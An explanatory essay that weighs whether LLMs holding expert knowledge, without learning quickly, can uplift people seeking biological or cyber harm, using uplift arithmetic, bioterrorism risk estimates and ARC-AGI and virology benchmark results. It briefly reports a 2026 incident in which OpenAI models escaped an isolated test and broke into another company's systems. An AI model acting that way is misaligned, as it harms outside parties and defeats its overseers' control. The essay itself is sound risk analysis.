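# Is stored expertise enough for AI to aid weapons and cyber misuse?

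## What is the argument, and which terms does it rest on?

AI misuse is a person's deliberate use of an artificial intelligence system to cause harm. Much of the concern is about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. LLMs learn from enormous collections of text and can answer questions about virology or write computer code. Researchers, AI companies and governments worry that such a system could help someone make a biological, chemical or radiological weapon, or break into computer networks. A separate worry is autonomous AI, meaning systems that pursue their own goals and escape human control. People often group both dangers under catastrophic risk, but they depend on different abilities.

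Some sceptics about catastrophic AI risk define intelligence as the ability to learn new skills quickly, from little experience. LLMs need vast amounts of text to learn what they know, so these efficiency-based sceptics conclude that LLMs are much less dangerous than they look. The reply is that a person bent on harm may not need an AI system that learns. The system has already stored methods that other people worked out, and the person can do whatever adapting the job requires. Both sides rely on a distinction from the psychology of human intelligence.

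### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

In the 1940s the psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed that intelligence tests measure at least two different abilities. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve problems for which one has no stored method, such as finding the rule behind a sequence of strange shapes. Crystallized intelligence is the knowledge and practised skill a person has built up, such as vocabulary, long division and how to read a balance sheet. Part of the evidence for separating them is that scores on fluid tests tend to fall from early adulthood, while vocabulary holds steady or improves for decades. For example, a retired surgeon may be slower than a student at a new kind of puzzle but still know far more about surgery.

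Cattell also proposed that people develop crystallized skill by applying fluid ability to learning, a view psychologists call investment theory. In humans, then, extensive expertise is decent evidence that the person had fluid ability when they acquired it.

Later psychologists merged Cattell's theory with a broader hierarchy of abilities to form the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, now the dominant framework in intelligence testing. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces one version of its list, with 16 broad abilities that include fluid reasoning and separate entries for general comprehension-knowledge and domain-specific knowledge. That separation matters for misuse because a person can know everything that educated adults usually know and still know no virology. In the context of weapons and hacking, crystallized expertise is specialist knowledge and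 procedural skill that a person or system has stored and can use without learning anything new.

### Skill, and the efficiency of acquiring it

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, applied the distinction to machines in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He complained that his field kept measuring skill at particular tasks, such as chess or video games, and treating the result as a sign of intelligence. That works well enough for people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, using abilities that would also serve for other things. A machine can acquire the same skill in other ways. Its developers can write the relevant knowledge into it or give it practically unlimited practice. In both cases they have, in Chollet's word, "bought" the skill.

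His example is a lookup table, a program that stores a huge number of game situations, each with a good response, and handles any new situation by finding the nearest stored one. With a dense enough sample of situations, it would master any video game, but it would have almost no capacity to deal with anything outside the sample.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how much skill a system gains across some range of tasks, relative to the knowledge it started with, the experience it went through, and how far the tasks differ from what it had already met. Take two systems with the same built-in knowledge and give them the same hours of practice on tasks that neither has seen. Whichever ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. Skill itself is only what the process leaves behind. (He offers this as a useful definition for research and expressly disclaims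 having found the one true definition, which should make anyone cautious about drawing conclusions on risk from the definition alone.)

In the formal part of the paper, Chollet also separates the "intelligent system", which does the learning, from the "skill program" it produces, a frozen snapshot of its competence at one task. Only the skill program runs in the test phase. It can handle some new situations within its task, but it doesn't learn new tasks. A non-fluid assistant, an AI system that has expert stored skill but handles unfamiliar problems poorly, is roughly a very large collection of such programs. How well that describes actual LLMs is open to dispute. *PotARCin* (2026) reports that recent models have nearly saturated ARC-AGI-1, the first of the puzzle benchmarks that came from Chollet's paper.

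### The sceptic's inference

Any serious attempt to cause a catastrophe will run into unexpected problems, such as equipment failing, people noticing, or defenders changing what they do. A system that learns poorly can cope only with situations close to those in its training data, so it will stall at the first real surprise and therefore cannot cause a catastrophe.

Opponents of this argument sometimes underrate it, and Chollet gives a good example in its support. OpenAI's program Five played the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people well below champion level found strategies within days that reliably beat it. An AI system trying to seize power against human resistance would be in Five's position, but it would face far more opponents, and they would have much more at stake.

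Two published sceptics come close to this inference, though their grounds differ slightly. The Turing Award winner Yann LeCun told the *Wall Street Journal* that warnings of existential peril were "complete B.S.", the journalist Mathew Ingram reports. LeCun argued that the models of the time were barely as smart as an animal, which is a claim more about their overall ability than about how efficiently they learn. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) compares each step from self-improving AI to superintelligence and lethal misalignment with the record of 2023 to 2025, and finds none of them in that record. His table of risks lists job losses, amplified bias and concentrated power as observable, and superintelligence misalignment and recursive self-improvement as speculative, but has no row for a person who uses an AI system to make a weapon.

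The reply concerns that missing row. "It cannot cope with surprises" implies "it will stall" only if nobody is on hand to get it going again. Chollet's own account allows for such help. He writes that task-specific skill is a perfectly good measure of success when one only wants the task handled as first specified, but that it falls short when a system has to deal with unplanned situations "without further human intervention". A malicious user can provide that intervention. Chollet also notes that a program's ability to handle novelty depends on what one counts as part of the system, and in particular on whether one includes the developer. The reply includes the user as well.

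### The reply in four premises

1. People can do serious harm by known methods. They need no new science, because earlier weapons programmes and earlier attackers have already done the discovering.
2. AI systems hold those methods at expert level. That covers procedure (what to do, in what order, what usually goes wrong) as well as facts.
3. The human user supplies intent, hands and adaptation. The user chooses the aim, does the physical work or runs the software, and responds when something unforeseen happens.
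4. Lack of expertise is what holds back some malicious people. They have the will and the means, and would get further if they knew how.

If all four premises are true, an AI system can make some malicious people more capable of serious harm, even if it learns nothing after training. This conclusion is about misuse and doesn't support fears of autonomous AI, because the third premise assumes that a human does all the work the assistant cannot. "Some" could mean three people or three thousand, and a person who becomes more capable of an attack may still be far from carrying one out.

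The premises also have to be true of the same harm and the same people. If AI systems were expert in methods that only a state could carry out, but weak on those within reach of a small group, the first two premises could each be true separately, yet little would follow about small groups. The fourth premise has to fit the same case too. A would-be attacker may also be stopped by a lack of money, materials or nerve, or by the police, and an adviser who supplies the missing knowledge doesn't remove those obstacles.

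The third and fourth premises in particular are in tension. The fourth is about people who lack expertise, and the third relies on them to adapt when things go wrong. But much of the ability to adapt, in a laboratory or inside someone else's network, is itself expertise, because it involves seeing that a result looks wrong and having a fair idea why. A novice, someone without specialist training in the field, may lack that ability. Some of it is tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to write down and so perhaps hard for an AI system to pass on. The reply looks strongest for people between novice and expert, who have enough training to improvise and a gap that stored expertise would fill. Experiments are needed to find out whether it also holds for complete beginners.

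An efficiency-based sceptic could reject the argument by denying that a system can be an expert without being a good learner, by denying that users can supply the missing adaptation, or by holding that expertise was never the obstacle. But Chollet's definition alone does not give her grounds to reject it, because she can keep the definition, agree that LLMs score badly on it, and accept all four premises without contradicting herself.

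### Who makes the reply, and who concedes it

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of LLMs, maintained in his March 2023 essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that LLMs have little to do with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. He argued that AI could still be dangerous, because "you don't have to be superintelligent to create serious problems". In the near term, he worried about "Mediocre AI" that is unreliable and very widely used. He thought the critical variable was power, often in the form of access, and gave the example of an idiot with the nuclear codes. The possible results he named included terrorism that leads to nuclear war and the deliberate spread of pathogens worse than covid-19. He gave no probability for these outcomes beyond insisting that it was above zero.

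Marcus reaches the conclusion by a different argument, in which the danger comes from access, scale and criminal intent, and the system need not be an expert. It could be a mediocre and unreliable adviser, which is close to the opposite of what the second premise describes. The passage he quotes from Europol, the EU's police agency, is about phishing, fraud and information that might help with terrorist financing or anonymous file sharing, not weapons expertise. So Marcus supports the general point that AI can do harm without general intelligence, but he doesn't argue for the claim about expert knowledge.

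Marcus has kept the two kinds of risk apart since. In June 2023 he told a reporter that he was not personally that concerned about extinction "at least for now", but that poor control over AI systems carried many other risks (Taipei Times, 2023). In December 2025 he was still calling LLMs a "dress rehearsal" for AGI, a phrase from the 2023 essay, and complaining that nobody can really align them (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025).

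Marcus is also one of the 33 co-authors of *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which makes this separation in its definitions. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It separately defines "Pandemic AI" as AI that can engineer and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI" as AI that can design and execute sophisticated, multi-stage campaigns against critical infrastructure. It states that such types of AI "can arrive before or after AGI".

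These definitions only partly fit the reply. They make dangerous capability independent of general intelligence, but Pandemic AI has to produce *new* pathogens by itself, whereas the reply is about people using known methods. An assistant could therefore satisfy all four premises and still fall well short of Pandemic AI. The paper also asserts the independence with little argument.

Hendrycks and colleagues offer measurements that are more useful to the reply than their definitions, up to a point. They score AI systems on ten abilities drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, each worth ten points. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, scored 9 for general knowledge and 10 each for mathematics and for reading and writing. It scored 0 for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep what it learns from recent experience. For on-the-spot reasoning, the ability on the list closest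 to fluid intelligence, it scored 7, up from GPT-4's 0 two years earlier. The points it missed included the one for adaptation, which tests whether a system can infer an unstated rule from feedback on its performance.

So one system can know a great deal and retain nothing new, as the reply assumes. The score of 9 is not evidence for the second premise, though, because it measures what most well-educated people know and excludes specialist know-how by design. GPT-5 also got none of the four points for avoiding hallucination, the confident production of falsehoods, which weakens the case for calling its knowledge expert.

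Chollet has also worried about harm from systems that he would not call intelligent. According to Shivar's *Understanding Persuasion in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, he argued in a 2018 essay that the big worry for the near and medium term was how companies and governments would use AI, not AI itself. He had manipulation in mind, and his *What worries me about AI* describes how anyone who collects enough personal data could build psychological profiles accurate enough to predict people's behaviour. He was not writing about weapons, and it would be wrong to cite him in support of the four premises. But his argument has the same structure, in that people supply the purpose and a system without general intelligence supplies the capability.

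*The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, makes the concession most plainly. It calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, but "even massive death from misuse" of AI that is not superintelligent "a real possibility". The essay doubts that a rogue AI would cause extinction because, it argues, AI systems depend on people for energy, chips and maintenance, they cannot physically hunt anyone, and people could step in at many points on the way to a fully automated economy. This argument doesn't rest on learning efficiency.

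Most of those obstacles do not apply to a human attacker, who can already act in the physical world and needs no automated economy. Richards and colleagues can therefore hold both positions consistently. Their chief examples of misuse are surveillance, disinformation and military use, and they do not say whether a lone attacker with a chatbot would get far. They grant that mass death through misuse is possible, but this is a weaker claim than the fourth premise.

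### Uplift and baseline

The fourth premise and the conclusion both depend on uplift, researchers' term for how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other tools available. An AI system may contain a complete set of instructions and still provide no uplift if the same person could have found them in a library. Researchers measure uplift against a baseline, usually internet access without AI.

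In a harmless example with invented figures, 200 people who have never repaired a bicycle each get a bike with faulty gears and an afternoon to fix it. Half of them may search the web and watch videos, and the other half may also consult a chatbot. If 40 of the first hundred succeed and 50 of the second, the uplift is 10 percentage points. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, is 1.25.

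The measured uplift depends on the baseline. If a third group of a hundred, with neither web access nor the chatbot, managed only 10 repairs, then the 50 successes with both would be an uplift of 40 points and a risk ratio of 5 over that group, but the web alone would have produced most of that gain. If the original comparison were instead run on professional mechanics, 98 out of 100 of whom succeed without the chatbot, the uplift could be at most 2 points, however good the chatbot's advice, because the mechanics already have the expertise it offers.

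## What does the human bring, and how is the assistant's share counted?

In the bicycle example, the person holds the spanner, notices that the gears still slip, and decides whether to continue, while the chatbot only gives advice. The work in misuse is split in much the same way. The person brings the intent, hands and adaptation described in the third premise, as well as persistence, money and access to equipment or networks. A non-fluid assistant brings recall, knowledge of procedure, and explanations it can rephrase as often as the person asks.

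Unlike a library, an assistant can respond to a reader's particular confusion. A textbook also contains facts and procedures, but a confused reader has to work out for herself which sentence she misunderstood. An assistant can also help with some of what looks like adaptation. If hundreds of people have written about the same fault, the assistant can recognise it from stored knowledge, which leaves the user with only the unfamiliar faults.

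Persistence is harder to supply from outside, and it seems to run out quickly. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimates how long lone attackers, or groups of up to five, would keep trying to make a biological weapon. Righetti drew on past plots, data on how terrorists prepare, and a survey of biosecurity experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting contests). As a rough check, he also looked at how long people stick to diets and gym memberships. Of the attackers who put in one month, he thinks about 32% would reach three months, 8% a year and 4% two years. An assistant that shortens a two-year project by six months would therefore help very few of them. To raise the overall success rate much, it would have to get results for people who would otherwise give up within three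 to six months.

### Ladders and gates

Carter Musheno offers a useful picture of all this in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. A ladder is everything the actor can use to get up there, such as expertise, money, materials, staff and access. Nobody starts at the bottom, and AI can add some of the missing rungs. (The height of the gate stands for how hard the harm is to achieve. It has nothing to do with how many people would die.)

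An assistant helps only when it supplies something the actor lacks, so the same assistant can matter a lot to one actor and hardly at all to another. The table roughly compares four actors.

| Actor | Usually has | Usually lacks | What stored expertise could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Time, perhaps some savings | Specialist knowledge, practised hands, equipment, a sense of when something has gone wrong | Much of the knowledge, but the other gaps remain |
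| Trained person from an adjacent field | General technical skill, some ability to improvise | The methods of the new field | The main missing piece, if access and materials are in reach |
| Expert | Methods, practice, often a workplace | Time, colleagues, knowledge outside the speciality | Speed, and help at the edges of the speciality |
| State programme | Money, staff, facilities, authority | Sometimes materials, secrecy or a rare specialist | Speed, and some know-how it cannot recruit |

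Resources vary enormously. Righetti assumes a budget of $10,000 to $1 million for an individual or very small group, and cites estimates of about $80 million for Iraq's biological weapons programme and $35 billion for the Soviet Union's. But money doesn't guarantee expertise. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that made sarin gas, spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, and turned to sarin after several failed attempts at biological agents. This partly supports the fourth premise, that lack of expertise holds back people who have the will and the means, but it doesn't show that good advice alone would have made the cult's biological work succeed.

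AI advice may help the most capable actors more than one would expect. CSIS cites an argument by David Allison and Stephen Herzog that AI could lower technical and tacit-knowledge barriers for states that already have nuclear scientists and a civilian nuclear industry. An ordinary person given the same advice about uranium enrichment would still lack centrifuges and uranium.

Cyber attacks fit the division of labour least well, because software can do the "physical" work too. Musheno's main example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The models climbed most of the ladder by themselves. An assistant that can do this needs much less from its user than the third premise assumes, and "non-fluid" is a doubtful description of it.

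### Skill, ability and the wish to do harm

In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier says AI is widening the gap between skill, which is roughly what a person understands, and ability, which is what the person can get done. The two used to go together. When seven members of the hacker group L0pht told the US Congress in 1998 that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes, they were partly boasting, but anyone who could have done it would have needed real skill. Later, "script kiddies" with little understanding ran attack tools that others had written. As the tools spread, the number of potential attackers grew.

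Script kiddies are an excellent precedent for the reply to the efficiency-based sceptic. Their tools could not learn, yet they enabled people who knew very little to do damage. The precedent applies less well to biology, because an attack tool carries out the attack, while someone who reads an explanation of a laboratory technique still has to do the laboratory work.

Schneier also writes that many virus researchers know how to make a biological weapon and any doctor knows how to poison someone. His theory is that murderous doctors are rare because the long training that gives people these skills also gives them a moral code. If he is right, an AI system that provides the ability without the training removes an unplanned safeguard.

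The combination of intent and skill would be rare even if training had no moral effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that one person in a million wants to commit mass murder and one in 10,000 has the skill for a certain method. If the two are unrelated, one person in ten billion has both, or fewer than one person in today's population. If an assistant raised the share with the ability to one in 100, about 80 people would have both, even though nobody's motives or morals had changed.

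Righetti's estimates point against Schneier. Among people able to engineer a virus, he estimates that 0.3 per million of those with a doctorate in laboratory biology would try to make one as a weapon each year, compared with 0.03 per million of those with only a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. He reasons that biologists are more aware that the option exists, and that people are more likely to attempt something they expect to work. Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, was an anthrax researcher. But these rates are one author's judgement, each with a range from ten times lower to ten times higher, and one suspect's case isn't enough to establish whether training restrains people.

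There is also disagreement about how many people would be willing to attempt a biological attack. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, argues that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because the technology was out of reach, and that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if it were widely available. Righetti also sets out a case for the opposite view, that most terrorists want attention for a cause more than the largest possible number of deaths, that simpler weapons serve them better, and that a contagious disease would also kill their own side. Both views explain why there have been so few attempts, so the historical record doesn't settle which is right. Better advice could enable many more attempts if many willing people are held back by technical difficulty, but it would make little difference if almost nobody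 is willing.

### Multiplying the steps

To count the assistant's share, researchers often break an attack into a chain of steps, all of which have to succeed. If the steps are independent, the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each one:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, used a chain like this to ask whether the many weak actors or the few powerful ones pose the greater biological risk. They assumed that an actor's chance of succeeding at each step rises with its power along an S-shaped curve, and that power is distributed according to a power law, with a few actors having a great deal and most having little.

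The number of steps in an attack strongly affects whether it is more likely to come from many weak actors or one strong one. Suppose 100 weak actors each have a 50% chance of completing any step, and one strong actor has a 90% chance. If the attack has a single step, the weak actors can expect 50 successes between them and the strong actor 0.9. With ten steps, the weak actors can expect about 0.1 and the strong actor about 0.35. *Who Should We Fear More* finds more generally that the likely perpetrator of an attack with many steps is powerful, but that weak actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators as the number of steps falls. An assistant that makes a step nearly certain to succeed in effect shortens the attack by one step.

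The next example, also with invented figures, applies the product to one novice and a non-fluid assistant, which improves only the two steps that depend on knowledge.

| Step | Depends on | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Knowledge | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 2 | Knowledge | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | Money and access | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | Hands | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | Adaptation | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| All five | | 0.36% | 1.92% |

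The novice's chance of success rises about 5.3-fold, even though the hardest step is as hard as before. The last three steps are the same in both products, so dividing the second product by the first cancels them and leaves (0.8 ÷ 0.3) × (0.8 ÷ 0.4), or about 5.3. On this model, an efficiency-based sceptic who is right that the assistant is useless for adaptation can still be wrong that it makes no difference.

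*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (Walsh, 2024) uses data from an OpenAI study to estimate expected deaths from a biological attack with and without a chatbot. OpenAI gave 100 people five written tasks on creating a biological threat, half of them with a chatbot and the internet and half with the internet alone. Experts scored the accuracy of the answers from 0 to 10. Walsh treated the scores as chances of success, multiplied the five together in 10,000 simulated runs, and assumed that a successful attack would kill 100,000 people. Expected deaths were 500 without the chatbot and 1,700 with it.

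That is a 3.4-fold increase, calculated from a trial in which, as Walsh notes, OpenAI found no statistically significant difference. An improvement of about 28% at each of five steps is enough to produce it (1.28⁵ ≈ 3.4), so multiplying the scores magnifies chance differences as well as real ones. A score of 7 out of 10 for a written answer also doesn't mean a 70% chance of doing what the answer describes. Walsh acknowledges that planning is distinct from carrying out a plan, and offers the figures to demonstrate the method. The figures are not useful for estimating how many people a chatbot might kill.

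### Where the product goes wrong

If the novice has no chance of completing the adaptation step, the overall chance of success is zero with or without the assistant. This is the sceptic's inference in its simplest form, but it holds only if the user is as helpless at that step as the assistant. If the novice had a 1% chance at that step, the assistant would still raise the overall chance by the full 5.3-fold, though from a much lower starting point.

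The steps may also not be independent. Suppose a single quality, such as general competence, determines who passes all five. Then the most competent 20% of people pass the last and hardest step, and they pass the easier ones too, so the overall success rate is 20%. Giving everyone better knowledge would not raise that rate, because everyone who could pass the last step already knew enough to pass the others.

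In a hypothetical group of 100 people attempting a two-step task, 50 can pass the knowledge step and 50 can pass the practical step. If an assistant gets everyone through the knowledge step, 50 people complete the task.

- If the same 50 people could pass both steps, 50 succeeded before. The assistant has added nothing.
- If the two abilities are unrelated, 25 succeeded before, and the assistant has doubled the number.
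- If the people who could do the practical work were exactly those who lacked the knowledge, nobody succeeded before. The assistant has made all the difference.

Separate tests of each step would give the same results in all three cases. A person from an adjacent field could gain so much because she resembles the third case, with practical ability and a specific gap in knowledge.

Several of Righetti's reviewers raised the same problem. They told him that anyone able to do the difficult laboratory work is probably also unusually capable or determined, and so more likely to manage the rest of an operation. He therefore raised his estimate of operational success for that group, using judgement rather than a formal correlation. If knowledge and practical ability are also correlated, the simple product exaggerates the assistant's share.

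Some steps can also be far harder than others. Sandberg and Nelson found that the hardest step in such a chain mainly limits actors, and Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, claims that biology has a step like that. He argues that how a new organism spreads depends overwhelmingly on the environment it enters, so nobody can calculate it from the design. He says finding out is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps, so actors with few resources fail. On his account, greater fluid intelligence would not help, even in a superintelligent AI, because the necessary data don't exist.

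Montague asserts his figures without measurements to support them. His argument is about novel agents and mostly doesn't address known methods, which are the subject of the reply's first premise. He also says Sandberg and Nelson found that the many weak actors account for most of the danger, but in their abstract they claim this only for chains with few enough steps.

Finally, a fixed probability describes a person poorly. The US National Academies criticised the government's 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment for modelling terrorists' deliberate decisions as random events, when real attackers respond to what defenders do. An attacker can choose a route that avoids her weakest step, or try again. In the five-step example, three attempts at the last step, each with a fresh 20% chance, would raise overall success from 0.36% to 0.88% without AI, and from 1.92% to 4.7% with it. But another attempt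 only has a fresh chance if she changes something, and someone who can't tell why she failed may fail in the same way all three times.

### Relative uplift, absolute risk and the number who try

In the example, "5.3 times more likely" and "1.56 percentage points more likely" describe the same change. The first figure is relative uplift, or the risk ratio, and the second is absolute uplift. The two measures can rank people in opposite orders. Suppose an expert's chances at the five steps are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, which multiply to 36.3%. If an assistant raises the first two to 0.95, her overall chance becomes 40.4%. Her risk ratio is only 1.1, but she has gained 4.1 percentage points, well over twice the novice's gain. A study that reports only ratios would hide this larger gain and make the novice seem to be the only concern.

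The number of people who try matters as much as either figure. If one novice makes one attempt every ten years, the assistant shortens the average wait for a success from about 2,800 years to about 520. If 50 novices each make one attempt a year, the wait falls from over five years to about one, although the risk ratio is 5.3 in both cases.

In computer crime, AI can also change the number of attempts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. It separates three kinds of uplift: efficacy (a better chance per attack), volume (more attacks) and target (larger or better-defended victims). An assistant that writes attacks ten times as fast as its user, but no better, could produce ten times as many successful attacks even though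 each attempt is no more likely to succeed (a risk ratio of 1). A trial that gives every participant one task and one afternoon would not measure this increase in volume.

For biology, Righetti has made the most explicit attempt to get from uplift to absolute risk. He multiplies the number of people with the resources by their chance of succeeding in the laboratory, their chance of succeeding operationally, the rate at which such people try, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths, and the deaths that would follow. He imagines a future AI system that enables 10 percentage points more science graduates to do the laboratory work and also helps with operational planning. In his model, this raises the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. His 90% ranges are very wide, running from 0.02% to 1.4% without the system and from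 0.15% to 13% with it. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

Some of that sevenfold rise comes from motive rather than capability, because Righetti also assumes that everyone below doctoral level would try twice as often in the AI scenario. His figures also imply a change in who the attacker is likely to be. Without AI, his doctoral group of about 150,000 people accounts for most of the expected attacks, even though his graduate group has 20 million. Multiplying out his central estimates for the AI scenario gives the graduates about three fifths of the total.

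## Can an AI system have expertise without learning quickly?

The assistant in the five-step example was very good at the knowledge steps and useless at adaptation. People's abilities are rarely so uneven. Melanie Mitchell (2026) observes in *Jagged Intelligence* that people who are good at one task are often good at similar ones, whereas AI systems do very well on some problems and fail on others that look much the same. A sceptic might still doubt that a system that learns badly can be an expert, and so reject the second premise.

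The obvious check is to compare one model's score on a test of specialist knowledge with its score on unfamiliar problems. In 2025 this comparison fairly clearly supported the reply. It no longer works on OpenAI's best models, because they do well on both.

### o3 on puzzles and on virology

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. It is a reasoning model, meaning that it generates a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers.

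*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) tests quick learning with the second of the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, usually two to five. An unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the solver must crop the picture to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes, and fit each one into the matching hole. Other puzzles have rules that depend on context, or steps that each depend on the result of the last. Historical facts, scientific training and even language do not help the solver.

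The researchers tried candidate puzzles on 407 people and kept only those that at least two people had solved. On the final set, people succeeded in 75% of their attempts, averaged by puzzle. The common claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 means that somebody solved each puzzle, not that a typical person solves them all. Performance had no clear relationship with occupation or with experience in mathematics or programming, as one would hope for in a test of fluid intelligence.

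o3 scored 3.0% at its medium setting. Chollet and colleagues regard anything below 5% as probably noise, so this is effectively zero.

In the same year, o3 took the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory work and troubleshooting experiments. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, and a candidate gets credit only for picking exactly the correct statements from a list. Götting and colleagues (2025), who created the test, reported that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on questions matched to each expert's field.

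o3 scored about twice as high as specialists on virology and less than a twentieth as high as ordinary people on the puzzles. It would be hard to find a person with that profile. These results suggest that an AI system can have expert knowledge and still be very bad at some kinds of unfamiliar problems.

However, the experts' average of 22.1% on the virology test doesn't show how often virologists are wrong at work, where they can look at their own samples, ask a colleague and try again. The images are probably not what makes the test so hard, because *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a version with 279 questions, gives an expert score of 21.1% on the 107 that need no images. According to the report, the test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge relevant to misuse, not the ability to carry out a misuse project. The result therefore supports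 the second premise only for laboratory troubleshooting in virology, not for chemistry, radiological weapons or the whole of a biological attack.

"Non-fluid" also slightly understates o3's ability to handle new problems. The same version scored 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1, where most puzzles have a single rule, and an earlier preview version reached 88% at an estimated cost of $20,000 per puzzle. But o3 failed when several rules interacted.

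### One model, two ARC-AGI scores

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is a less clear case. Anthropic reported that it scored about 69% on ARC-AGI-2, close to the average person's score and far above o3's. It was also good at finding security flaws, and by Anthropic's own count had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown ones in open-source software.

A month later, Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the next benchmark in the series. That was still the best result among the four leading models in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). (Chollet co-founded the foundation, which runs the benchmarks.)

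ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, has a few controls, and must find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The designers avoid words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The score depends on how many moves a player needs, as well as on how far it gets. If a typical successful person finishes a level in *h* moves and the AI system needs *a* moves, the system's score for that level is

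S = (h / a)²

with a cap that limits the credit for beating the human figure. A system that finishes every level in twice as many moves as a person therefore scores 25%, not 50%. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth only one fifteenth of the total. A system that finished only the first level of every game, in about 3.7 times the human number of moves, would score roughly 0.5%. So Opus 4.6's score could mean that it solved a few easy levels clumsily, which isn't much better than solving none.

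Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they played it. As with ARC-AGI-2, "humans can solve 100%" doesn't describe the average player. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's gameplay logs that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

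Opus 4.6 was a non-fluid assistant on ARC-AGI-3 but not on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 as measures of "passive fluid intelligence" and ARC-AGI-3 as a test of adapting on the fly. Perhaps the model could infer a rule from examples it was given but could not choose which experiments to run. This would matter less with a competent human user, who can choose the experiments and report the results.

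The foundation suspects that the ARC-AGI-2 scores of recent models also partly reflect stored skill. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles and then train it on the solutions. Its evidence is a test in which Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour code correctly in its reasoning, even though the prompt never mentioned ARC-AGI or explained which number stood for which colour. This is good evidence that Gemini 3 had seen ARC-AGI data in training, but it doesn't show how much that raised its score, or whether the same happened with Opus 4.6. If it did, the 69% partly reflects what Chollet calls bought skill.

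### When the interface lowers the score

A model needs a harness, the software that passes it the state of the game, returns its moves and controls what it can remember. The official ARC-AGI-3 harness was deliberately simple, so that the score would reflect the model rather than the engineering around it. When OpenAI examined the low score of its model GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, it found two problems with the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and it cut off the oldest part of the record once a game grew long. The model could therefore see its recent moves at each turn but not the plan behind them.

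When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with a running summary, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, still below the estimated human average. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but it also uses these settings in its own products, so the higher figure is more relevant for judging what a malicious user could get from the model.

The foundation's own experiments with Opus 4.6 had more mixed results. A harness from researchers at Duke University raised the model's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The foundation takes the first result as proof that the model had no trouble perceiving the grids and using the controls, and the second as proof that a special harness doesn't give it general ability. Both inferences seem right, as far as two games can support them. A very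 low ARC-AGI-3 score shows that a model can't succeed alone under those conditions, but it is weak evidence that the model would do as badly with good notes or with a person who supplied a strategy.

### The two scores rise together

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own system for managing what the model remembers, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the second harness, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It worked out the mechanics of each game and recorded them in a compact notation of its own. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more moves than people even after they could finish the games.

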